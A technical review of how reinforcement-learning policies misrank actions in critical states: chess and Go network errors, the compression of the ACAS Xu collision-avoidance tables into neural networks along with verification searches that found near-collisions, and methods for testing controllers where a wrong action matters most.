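Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, offer an explanation for why a policy can rank a winning move too low. They studied a smaller Leela network with 15 layers. They passed each layer's intermediate results through the policy output to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer.

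In 8,648 puzzle positions, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the last layers ranked it lower. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these positions, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68%. The value output was higher for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

The puzzles have one clearly winning line, so the true gaps are wide and these errors don't come from near-ties. The value output also usually ranked the moves correctly. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these positions, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training goal doesn't explain the errors either.

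The researchers suspected that the errors came from a learned preference for safe moves, which usually helps the network but fails when the best move is a sacrifice. To test this, they altered the network's internal activity near its output so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the collected positions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. This is good evidence that the preference causes many of the errors, although it doesn't show exactly how the network implements that preference.

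### Irrelevant stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. They added one or two stones to positions from recorded games, in places where the stones barely affected the result, so a good player should still make the same move. Unlike the altered Atari images, the added stones change the actual state, and the network's input shows the board correctly.

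To judge the results, the researchers used KataGo, the strongest of the four programs, with 800 search simulations per move. Each simulation follows a line of moves to a new position and evaluates it. A test counted as a success if

- the added stones changed the win probability by at most 0.1,
- the program's original move was still good, and
- its new move lowered the win probability by at least 0.5.

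When KataGo's network played without search, one stone was enough in 70% of games, and one or two stones in 92%. 48% of games yielded a position where the new move lowered the win probability by at least 0.9. In one example from a program with a small search, Black could have captured a large group of white stones but saved four of its own stones instead.

The action-value gap here was wide, although its size is an estimate from a stronger version of KataGo. People could check many of the errors themselves. In a sample of 100 cases, amateur players recognized all the bad moves from networks alone and 70% of those from programs that searched.

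In 99% of games, adding a single stone could also make KataGo's network misjudge the win probability by at least 0.5. Lan and colleagues suggest that the policy relies too heavily on the most recent moves, which the added stones replace in the input. Averaging the policy over two orders of the same moves lowered the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58% on one set of games.

These success rates show that most games have at least one altered position where the program fails. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, so the rates don't show that KataGo usually errs when someone adds a stone. Lan and colleagues also had no way to steer a program during a real game into a position where it would fail.

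### Endgames decided by half a point

The closest evidence linking nearly equal moves to a lost game comes from *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), which compared KataGo with an exact solver. The hardest tests were 22 endgame problems in which White wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58.2% of them without search.

Many errors occurred in positions with several long corridors of contested territory, where moves in different corridors were worth almost the same number of points. The network often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less. Because the winning margin is only half a point, that small difference can turn a win into a loss, which is the largest possible gap when moves are valued by wins instead of points.

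Husna and Müller used the solver to establish which moves lose, and plotted KataGo's estimates for two problems. In one, KataGo gave winning and losing moves similarly high win probabilities. In the other, it gave every move a probability below 0.4, including the only one that wins. They didn't report estimated gaps for the remaining problems, so the claim of a general link between similar values and errors is based on their interpretation of the positions.

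A second test suggests that KataGo's training does little to reward learning these differences. In an easier set of 345 positions, the strong network always chose a move that preserved the result, but it chose the locally most valuable move only 72.8% of the time. As in won chess positions, several moves lead to the same result, so the difference in points matters only when the margin is narrow.

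### How search corrects the ranking

The tournament of Ruoss and colleagues shows how much search helps. They ran AlphaZero and Leela in three ways: playing the most probable move, comparing the value output after each legal move, and searching with 400 simulations. The table gives Elo ratings, with the share of puzzles solved in parentheses:

| Program | Most probable move | Best value one move ahead | 400 simulations |
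|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

Looking one move ahead corrects many errors, as expected if the value output often ranks moves more accurately than the policy does. Longer search helps further because it reaches positions where the result is easier to judge.

At each step of a simulation, these programs choose the move with the highest

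Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move),

where Q is the average value found after the move so far, P is its policy probability and c is a constant. Probable moves get the first visits, and moves with good results get more of the later ones. After 50 visits, an untried move with a probability of 30% has a bonus of 2.1 × c, but one with a probability of 1% has a bonus of only 0.07 × c. A short search may therefore never try a winning move that the policy rates as very unlikely.

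This explains why a little search barely helped against the added stones in Go. The table gives the share of 19 games in which Lan and colleagues made KataGo choose a losing move:

| Simulations per move | One stone | One or two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured how search affects Leela's mistakes in 20.7 million chess endgame positions with three or four pieces. They counted mistakes exactly, using tablebases that give the result of every move under perfect play. Each position had at least one move that would change the result, and only such moves counted as mistakes. Leela's strong network made 47,586 mistakes without search, or one in 435 positions, and 714 with a search of 400 simulations.

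Their case studies also compare estimated gaps with true ones. In each of these four positions, one move wins and the other only draws:

| Winning move: probability, value | Drawing move: probability, value | When search chose a winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.097, 0.348 | 0.107, 0.007 | after a few simulations |
| 0.073, 0.271 | 0.070, 0.283 | after a longer search |
| 0.356, 0.105 | 0.348, 0.146 | after about 2,700 simulations |
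| 0.284, 0.850 | 0.323, 0.914 | after about 12,000 simulations |

In the last three positions, the drawing move's estimated value is higher than the winning move's by less than 0.07. A certain win should have a value of 1, so the estimates for the winning moves are too low by 0.15 to 0.89. The true gap is wide in all four positions, but large estimation errors narrowed or reversed it. Search corrected the order by replacing these early estimates with values from later positions. In the third position, the winning move's average value rose sharply once the search was deep enough to confirm the win.

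Search can still fail if the network also misjudges the later positions. On KataGo's hard endgame problems, 100 visits raised the strong network's success rate from 58.2% to 73.6%, but much longer searches eventually lowered it. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. *Impartial Games* describes a chess position where Leela examined more than a million positions and still missed a forced mate that a conventional engine would find almost at once.

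Search also requires predicting the result of each action. The rules of a game make exact predictions possible, but a vehicle's controller would need an accurate model of the road and other drivers.

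## A collision-avoidance table compressed into neural networks: simulation against exhaustive search

Engineers can use a probabilistic model of how two aircraft will fly over the next minute or so to calculate every action value in advance and store the results in a table for the aircraft to look up. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems whose development the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded, works this way. The table for ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, was too large for existing avionics. Researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks, which have become a standard test case for neural network verification.

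### A table of scores for five advisories

In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain how engineers build such a table. The engineers list the possible states and advisories and model how the aircraft and pilots will behave. They set a large penalty for a collision and a smaller one for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. A program then works backwards in time from the moment of collision, calculating the expected total penalty for every advisory in every state. These totals are action values, which the engineers call scores.

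Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the ACAS Xu table for horizontal manoeuvres. Its states combine seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction to the intruder
- the intruder's relative heading
- the speeds of the two aircraft (two quantities)
- the time until they lose vertical separation
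- the previous advisory

There are five possible advisories. Weak left and weak right mean turning at 1.5 degrees per second, strong left and strong right mean turning at 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict" means no turn.

The table holds five scores for each of 120 million states and takes up over 2 GB, even after engineers cut the number of entries by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 MB so that the system could run on older certified hardware. Their first network had about 600,000 parameters and needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

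The system needs the scores, so storing only the best advisory for each state would not be enough, though it would also save space. When the sensors leave the state uncertain, the system averages the scores over several possible states. It also combines the scores for different intruders and adjusts them during flight for considerations the table leaves out. The network therefore had to reproduce the values as well as their order.

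### The asymmetric loss

Training the network with ordinary squared error gave accurate scores. But in many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, and the network often ranked them in the wrong order. Where the table's best advisory was a turn, the network's advisory matched it only 72–74% of the time.

Julian and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that it penalizes errors more heavily when they push the advisories towards the wrong order. It multiplies the squared error if the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times the other one, because each state has four other advisories. Julian and colleagues give only this ratio, so the following example uses multipliers of 8 and 2:

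| | Weak left | Clear of conflict | Choice | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | −2.00 | −2.20 | weak left | | |
| Network A | −2.15 | −2.10 | clear of conflict | 0.0325 | 0.2000 |
| Network B | −1.85 | −2.30 | weak left | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |

Both networks are off by 0.15 for weak left and by 0.10 for clear of conflict, so they have the same squared error. Network A's errors close the 0.2 gap between the two values and reverse their order, while network B's errors widen the gap. The asymmetric loss is 8 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.10² = 0.20 for A, about six times B's.

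With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories. It disagreed with the table in 2.02% of all states, including the many that need no turn. Decision trees of up to 100 MB disagreed in more than 6%.

The comparison is good evidence that squared error works badly for near-ties, since changing the loss recovered most of the lost advisories. It doesn't show how dangerous it was to lose them, because Julian and colleagues published neither the sizes of the gaps nor a simulation comparing the two losses. The asymmetric loss also doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong choice. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action could have serious consequences, but this loss penalizes confusing weak left with strong left as much as confusing left with right if the scoring errors are the same.

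### Results in simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues then let the table and the networks steer an aircraft through simulated encounters with varied flight paths and sensor noise. They counted near mid-air collisions, which Katz and colleagues define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these are thought to end in a collision.

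| Controller | Encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000 | Alerts | Reversed advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Single network | 1.5 million | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first set | 10 million | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| 45 networks, second set | 10 million | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
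| 45 networks, final set | 10 million | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The single network had fewer near-collisions than the table it copied. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the states between the table's grid points, where their table used the scores of the nearest point and the network's scores varied smoothly. However, Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as interpolating between grid points, and a table read that way might have had fewer near-collisions than one that used the nearest point.

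The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. They also updated the table because it too often interrupted an alert with "clear of conflict" before the danger had passed.

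The first set of small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the updated table. One cause was a jump in the table's scores. When an alert is already active, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict" in the region where the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight paths. Far from the intruder, this score is about zero outside the region and −15 or lower inside it. The networks fitted the jump badly, and training on it also made their scores less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the program calculate it separately and subtract it afterwards. The near-collision rate then fell from 1.846 to 1.564 per 10,000.

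The final set, at 1.451, did about as well as the table. If every encounter counts equally, the networks had 1,451 near-collisions and the table had 1,472. Two independent samples of this size would often differ by more than 21 through chance alone. The final networks reversed their advisories somewhat more often than the table. However, the small networks avoided some near-collisions that the table did not. In one encounter they alerted seven seconds earlier, and in another they turned the aircraft the other way.

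### When a wider gap gets in the way

The improvement from the second set to the final one came from correcting a side effect of the asymmetric loss. During flight, ACAS Xu applies *online costs*, adjustments that let engineers tune its behaviour without recalculating the table. After a strong turn, one of these costs lowers the scores for weak turns and "clear of conflict" to keep the system from ending a strong alert too early. The online costs often failed to change the networks' choices because the loss had widened the gaps between action scores, as advantage learning does.

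Suppose a small network can't distinguish two states. In the first, weak left scores −1 and strong left scores −3. In the second, they score −3 and −5, so the gap is 2 in both. With squared error, the network would learn the averages, −2 and −4, and preserve the gap. With multipliers of 8 and 2, the loss is lowest at about −1.2 for weak left and −4.3 for strong left, which widens the gap to 3.1.

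Suppose the previous advisory was strong left, and an online penalty lowers the score for weak left by 2.5. In the table, strong left is then the best advisory in both states. In the network, weak left falls only to −3.7, which is still above strong left's −4.3. The aircraft therefore eases its turn too early and may later need another alert, possibly in the opposite direction.

Julian and colleagues solved this by applying the online costs before selecting the advisory to be treated as best in the loss. In the example, that advisory is now strong left. The network learns values of roughly −2.3 for weak left and −3.2 for strong left, and the online cost changes the choice as intended. In the simulations, reversals fell from 4.35% to 3.14%.

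### Searching backwards from a collision

Simulation can estimate how often a controller fails, but it can't prove that it never will. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a given range. For example, it can check that a network always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Such proofs cover one decision at a time, so they don't show that the aircraft stays safe over a whole encounter.

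Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters under conditions that favour the controller. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The controller issues one advisory per second. The search works as follows:

1. The program divides all possible near-collisions into small cells. Each cell covers a narrow range of positions, headings and speeds, together with one current advisory and one of two vertical cases: either the aircraft are at the same altitude or they are closing vertically. The coarsest cells were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide, which gave 1,267,200 of them.
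2. For each cell, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It knows the turn rate, so it can run the equations of motion backwards exactly.
3. It rounds these earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on them, and keeps only the states in which a network would have issued the required advisory.
4. It repeats the process from the states it kept. If none remain, the cell can't be reached. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the program has found a complete path from normal flight to a near-collision.
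5. It replays the encounter from the start of this path using the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, it makes the grid finer and searches again.

Rounding the inputs makes the search finite, because the controller then behaves like a large lookup table. Bak and Tran prove that making the grid finer must eventually produce either a proof that a version with rounded inputs is safe or a near-collision under the original networks.

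For the full range of speeds, the search usually found a near-collision with the original networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four such cases in detail:

| Case | Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate alert | 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but too little |
| Turn into danger | 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was clear of the intruder's path and turned back into it |
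| Fast own aircraft | 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft kept turning right in the last few seconds |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near-collision |

In the second and most troubling case, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft had already crossed its path. The published positions and speeds imply that the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the controller advised right turns for 54 consecutive seconds. The aircraft turned 88 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other.

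In the first case, the existing range left the controller enough time to choose a safe advisory. A steady strong left turn, starting when the controller instead turned right, would have kept the aircraft more than 6,000 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have helped by allowing an earlier turn, but an earlier turn was not necessary.

The fourth case probably has a different cause. The advisory switched just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, a tiny change in the real world but the largest possible jump in the network's input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near-collision.

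### Which speeds are dangerous

Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions, drawing starting positions and speeds evenly from the whole permitted range. In the unsafe encounters at equal altitude, the aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. One sentence in the paper says that the intruder was usually slow and the aircraft fast, but these averages and the rest of the paper contradict it.

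These random simulations found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, or about one in 88,000, and 0.07 per 1.5 million when the aircraft were closing vertically. The backward search also found failures at more extreme speeds. In 150 million random encounters with vertical closing, no unsafe case had an own speed above 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

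Bak and Tran then limited the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide, they took about 32 minutes to prove that the version with rounded inputs was safe. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, which can choose differently between grid points. It also checks for near-collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

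Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid both limits for networks that issue vertical advisories. They start with rules already proved safe for an unlimited time, then check whether every advisory from the network obeys them. The proof succeeded in some scenarios, and in others the check identified the regions where the network was unsafe.

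### Why the two results are compatible

The simulations of Julian and colleagues estimate an average near-collision rate over varied encounters. They didn't show that the networks were safe, since even the final set had about 1,450 near-collisions in 10 million encounters. Bak and Tran's search shows that the networks can fail even without sensor noise or unpredictable intruders, but it doesn't estimate how often such failures would occur in real traffic.

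Some of the failures would be very rare. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 600 knots as the maximum ground speed assumed by the ACAS X standards, and an intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at about 650 knots. Three of the four cases in the table exceed that limit, but the case with the slow intruder doesn't, so restricting the speeds to the standards' range would not remove every failure.

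The two studies also used slightly different networks. Julian and colleagues' small networks had 45 units in each hidden layer, and Bak and Tran's had 50, so the rate of 1.451 per 10,000 may not apply to the networks that failed in the search.

Nobody has published a test of the uncompressed table from the same starting positions, which is a more important gap in the evidence. If the table also turned the aircraft into danger, the fault would lie in its design or its coarse grid, whereas if it avoided the intruder, the fault would lie in the compression.

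*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the ACAS Xu tables and provides evidence for both possibilities. The networks matched 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" advisories but only 57–70% of the turn advisories, which suggests that compression changes many of the advisories that matter most. However, the five tables have about 90 million states each, while the table used by Julian and colleagues has 120 million in total. The networks may therefore have learned from a different version, which would explain part of the mismatch.

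Boniol and colleagues also checked the tables against ten properties from *Reluplex* that the system was expected to satisfy. Four of the ten failed in at least one table, including some that *Reluplex* had proved for some of the networks. The tables therefore don't always behave as experts expect, although a violated property isn't itself a collision.

It is also unclear whether narrow gaps caused the failures, because Bak and Tran published the advisories but not the scores behind them. In the case where the aircraft turned into danger, a single action flip can't be the whole explanation, because the controller could change its advice every second but kept advising right turns. Small errors might have repeatedly changed the outcome of near-ties in favour of a right turn, or the networks might have been badly wrong throughout that region. The table itself might also have favoured the turn.

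### Hybrids that keep part of the table

One way to remove compression errors is to store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced such a hybrid in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, engineers divide the possible states into boxes and use a verification program to check whether the network agrees with the table throughout each box. They keep the table's entries for any box that fails. In flight, the system looks for a stored entry first and runs the network only if it finds none. The 2021 study covered a small part of the problem, with both aircraft's speeds fixed and no time left before the loss of vertical separation.

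Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of states the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

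In the vertical system, the corrections take up over 99% of the memory, although the networks are wrong in only about 2% of states. A more compact format could reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB. The real systems have far more states, so these sizes can't be used to estimate what a complete hybrid would need.

Training the networks to pick the best advisory worked much better than training them to reproduce all the scores, typically reducing the number of corrections at least tenfold for small networks. This fits the earlier finding that accurate values don't guarantee the right order. But these networks no longer output the scores needed to add online costs or to combine results for several intruders.

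The hybrid matches the table at every grid point. Between points, it rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point, whereas the 2021 method checked whole boxes. Christensen and colleagues also suspect that the jump from −180 to 180 degrees causes errors in the horizontal networks. They suggest giving the networks the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly across that jump.

Boniol and colleagues used *binary decision diagrams* instead of networks. These work like decision trees but store any repeated part only once. They reduced each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, about 12 MB for all five, without changing any advisory. This saves nearly as much memory as the networks do. But like the best-advisory networks, the diagrams omit the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once.

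An exact copy also reproduces any mistakes in the table. If the table would turn the aircraft into danger in the case that Bak and Tran found, a hybrid or a decision diagram would do the same.

### The system's status in 2025 and 2026

The networks remain a research proposal. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues described the ACAS X logic as a lookup table and neural compression as a subject of recent research. The FAA has a technical standard under which manufacturers can seek approval for equipment that uses ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. Engineers tested ACAS Xa in simulations, 279 scripted flight encounters and nine months of trial operation across the United States.

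Neural networks would need further evidence because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to show that a trained model behaves correctly in all the conditions it is meant for. Christensen and colleagues argue that a finite set of tests can't show this. When they published their hybrids in August 2026, the agency's latest proposed guidance was still open for consultation.

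## Tests that force or search for wrong actions in critical states

Bak and Tran found dangerous encounters by working backwards from collisions, which requires exact equations of motion. Engineers who lack these equations need another way to find the states where a wrong action would have severe consequences. The easiest is to check the network's own action values, but these contain the errors the engineers are trying to find.

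### Scores from the network's own values

At the narrow gate described earlier, driving straight is worth 10 and either turn is worth −90. Suppose a network's estimate is 60 too low for driving straight, 60 too high for the left turn and 50 too high for the right turn. Its estimates are then −50 for straight, −30 for left and −40 for right, so the vehicle turns left and crashes. The estimated gap is 10, far wider than the gaps on the open road, so an engineer who checks only narrow gaps would skip this state.

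*Zero Collapse* (2026) reports a measured case of this kind from a bidding task. The correct value was about 10 for bids below a threshold and about 15 just above it. In the training run the paper examines, the learned values instead dropped sharply at the threshold.

Two other common scores are the action spread and the best value minus the average value. If the values are correct, the second equals the average loss from one random action.

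| State | Gap | Spread | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fork | 0.1 | 100 | 33.4 |
| Gate, correct values | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Gate, faulty network | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The faulty network underestimates all three scores at the gate, but its spread of 20 is still a hundred times the spread on the open road. The estimated spread can therefore flag a state as critical even when the network ranks the actions wrongly, as long as the network has learned to give them widely different scores there.

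For networks that output action probabilities, engineers often estimate how critical a state is from the difference between the highest and lowest log-probability, so states where the policy is uncertain count as less critical. *CARL* (2025) found the opposite in agents built on language models, whose actions varied more in critical states than elsewhere. *BET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also treats uncertainty as a warning, and flags states that are far from clusters where the controller always takes the same action. Neither warning would flag the gate if the network confidently turned left there every time.

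### Forcing random actions and playing on

A more direct test forces a wrong action and measures what happens. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *true criticality* of step t as

c(t, n) = average return under the controller's own policy − average return when random actions replace its next n choices.

To estimate the drop, the program saves the game at step t and plays on normally. It then reloads the save at least ten times, each time taking a different set of n random actions before the controller takes over again.

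This is too slow to do during play, so Grushin and colleagues calibrated a quick score against it. For networks with action values, the quick score is the estimated spread. They made 1,000 measurements for each of two networks on two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, which took about a week on one computer. For each level of the quick score, they found the drop that 95% of the measurements stayed below. The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which the drop stays within a chosen tolerance at that confidence level.

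The calibration worked well on held-out measurements, where the drop stayed below the 95% limit in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the network and the number of random actions. The quick score itself was much less reliable. One Pong network seemed to underestimate how much mistakes would matter in some situations, even though it averaged between 20 and 21 points out of 21.

In Beamrider, Grushin and colleagues checked the quick score one step before the player's ship was destroyed. For A3C, which outputs probabilities, the score was in its top 5% in 47% of these cases. For APE-X, a form of deep Q-network, the estimated action spread was in its top 5% in only 22% of cases. Both figures beat the 5% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that a person who supervised 5% of A3C's decisions could prevent almost half its losses. However, nobody intervened in the experiment, and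 a warning one step before destruction may come too late.

Their definition can also miss a critical state when the controller's own action is the bad one. At the gate, the faulty network turns left and gets −90. A random action goes straight a third of the time and gets −56.7 on average, so the true criticality is −33.3 and the gate looks harmless. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the quick score staying high in such states.

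They chose random actions over the network's lowest-ranked action because the lowest-ranked action may not be bad. At the gate, the faulty network ranks driving straight last, so forcing its "worst" action would save the vehicle. In Korkmaz's forced-action tests, the lowest-ranked action of robustly trained networks did less harm than the second-ranked one, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

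### Searching a model for the decisions that matter

With a model of the environment, a program can rank states without using the network's values at all. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, define a state's importance as

rank(s) = max P(s, a) − min P(s, a), taken over the available actions a,

where P(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve after action a. This is an action spread with safety in place of reward, so a disaster counts fully even if the reward function barely penalizes it. The test works in rounds:

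1. For every state, the program calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe over all policies that the model still allows.
2. It marks a state as safe if even the lowest probability meets the requirement, and as unsafe if even the highest one fails it.
3. It ranks the states and looks up what the controller does in the most important ones.
4. It deletes the actions that the controller didn't choose there from the model, then starts again.

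This procedure can trace a crash back to a harmless-looking choice. In the earlier example, a fork has a gate on its right branch. The fork's importance is 0 at first, because a perfect driver can pass the gate. The gate's importance is 1, so the program checks it and finds that the controller turns into the wall. After the deletion, the right branch always ends in a crash, so the fork's importance rises to 1. In the next round, the program checks which way the controller goes at the fork.

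In a small grid world where the controller had to avoid lava, Pranger and colleagues classified all 196 states as safe or unsafe after looking up the controller's action in only 33. When the program looked up states in random order, it had to check almost all of them. The controller, which had always started from the same place in training, was safe when it started from 145 of the states and unsafe from the other 51. A second controller, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible.

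The controllers for a drone task with 25,517 states and random wind were designed to be safe. In the two windiest settings, the test found 15 and 775 states from which the controller was unsafe even though a safe policy existed. For the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, the researchers grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but an unsafe state could go undetected if all the tested states in its group were safe.

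The guarantees hold only for the model, so they don't cover a gust of wind or a slippery patch that the model leaves out. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method that needs only a simulator. The program searches for one successful run and backs up whenever it fails, which reveals *boundary states*, safe states where one action can make failure certain. It then starts the controller at or near these states, or forces every combination of k actions just before them. With three actions and k = 4, this takes 81 tests per boundary state. The method doesn't rely on the controller's values, but it finds only the boundary states along one successful run.

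### The worst small error

Random actions are a poor model of the small errors that a trained robot makes. Ciftci and colleagues therefore measure the largest drop that such an error can cause:

C(s) = max over all errors u of at most ε of [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a + u)],

where a is the expert's action and Q is the value of success if the trained imitator continues from there. Their method, SCRIM, trains two networks around the finished imitator. One adds small disturbances to its actions to make it fail, and the other estimates how much each disturbance raises the risk of failure.

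They also prove that, for smooth problems with small errors, the imitator's loss is at most roughly proportional to its squared action errors weighted by C(s). This result supports giving critical states more weight in training, as VIPER does with the spread. But contact between a gripper and an object isn't smooth, so the evidence for robots has to come from experiments.

One experiment disturbed the robot's actions at only some of its steps, in four simulated tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell:

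| | Stacking cubes | Turning a faucet | Inserting a peg | Hammering a nail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps disturbed | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Highest-scoring steps | 13 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Random steps | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring steps, half-trained networks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 23 |

The same disturbances did at least twice as much harm at high-scoring steps as at random ones. This comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the score, because the network that chose the disturbances was trained together with the one that computed the score. Random errors of the same maximum size barely changed the success rate when applied at the high-scoring steps. But when the researchers applied such errors at every step of the cube task, the success rate fell from 72% to 24%.

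The last row shows how much the score depends on a well-trained critic. With half-trained networks, high-scoring steps were no more vulnerable than random ones in three of the four tasks. Part of this drop may come from weaker disturbances, since the network that chose them was also half-trained.

Ciftci and colleagues then retrained the imitators with more weight on high-scoring states. The table gives success rates over 100 runs, with two scores based on ordinary action values for comparison:

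| Weighting | Cubes | Faucet | Peg | Hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Variance of action values | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| Best minus average value | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

The gains on the cube and hammer tasks are too large to be chance, but the gain on the faucet task could be. On the peg task, the original imitator was already accurate in the critical states, so giving them extra weight could correct little. SCRIM also helped choose training data. Training on the quarter of the data it selected gave an average success rate of 54.0%, compared with 47.0% for a random quarter.

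On a real robot arm, weighting raised the success rate from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, so the first gain could be due to chance. The measurement required 50 and 150 deliberately disturbed runs, which is acceptable for these tasks but not for driving a vehicle in traffic. The researchers suggest learning the scores in simulation when failures are costly.

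### Comparing a controller with its rivals

A low score in a hard situation doesn't prove that the controller made a mistake, because every policy might have failed. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, handle this by measuring *regret*:

regret in a scenario = return of the best reference policy − return of the controller.

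The REGUARD system searches for realistic network conditions in which a controller has high regret. It tested three learned controllers: Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video; Sage, which decides how fast to send data; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. For Sage and Park, it measured regret against standard hand-written algorithms. In one scenario with a fast connection and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than that of the standard algorithm BBR.

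In the scenarios the search found, Sage performed 63.8% worse on average than its best reference, and Park 43.5% worse. On normal traffic, the differences were 1.7% and 0.3%. When most jobs were small, Park kept sending them to slow servers while fast ones sat idle.

REGUARD then compares the controller's actions with those of the successful reference and turns the differences into short rules about the current state. One rule for Park applies when a small job arrives, a certain slow server has a backlog and a certain fast server has room. Other rules then list the acceptable servers, and the program picks the one that Park ranks highest. If no rule applies, the controller's action is unchanged.

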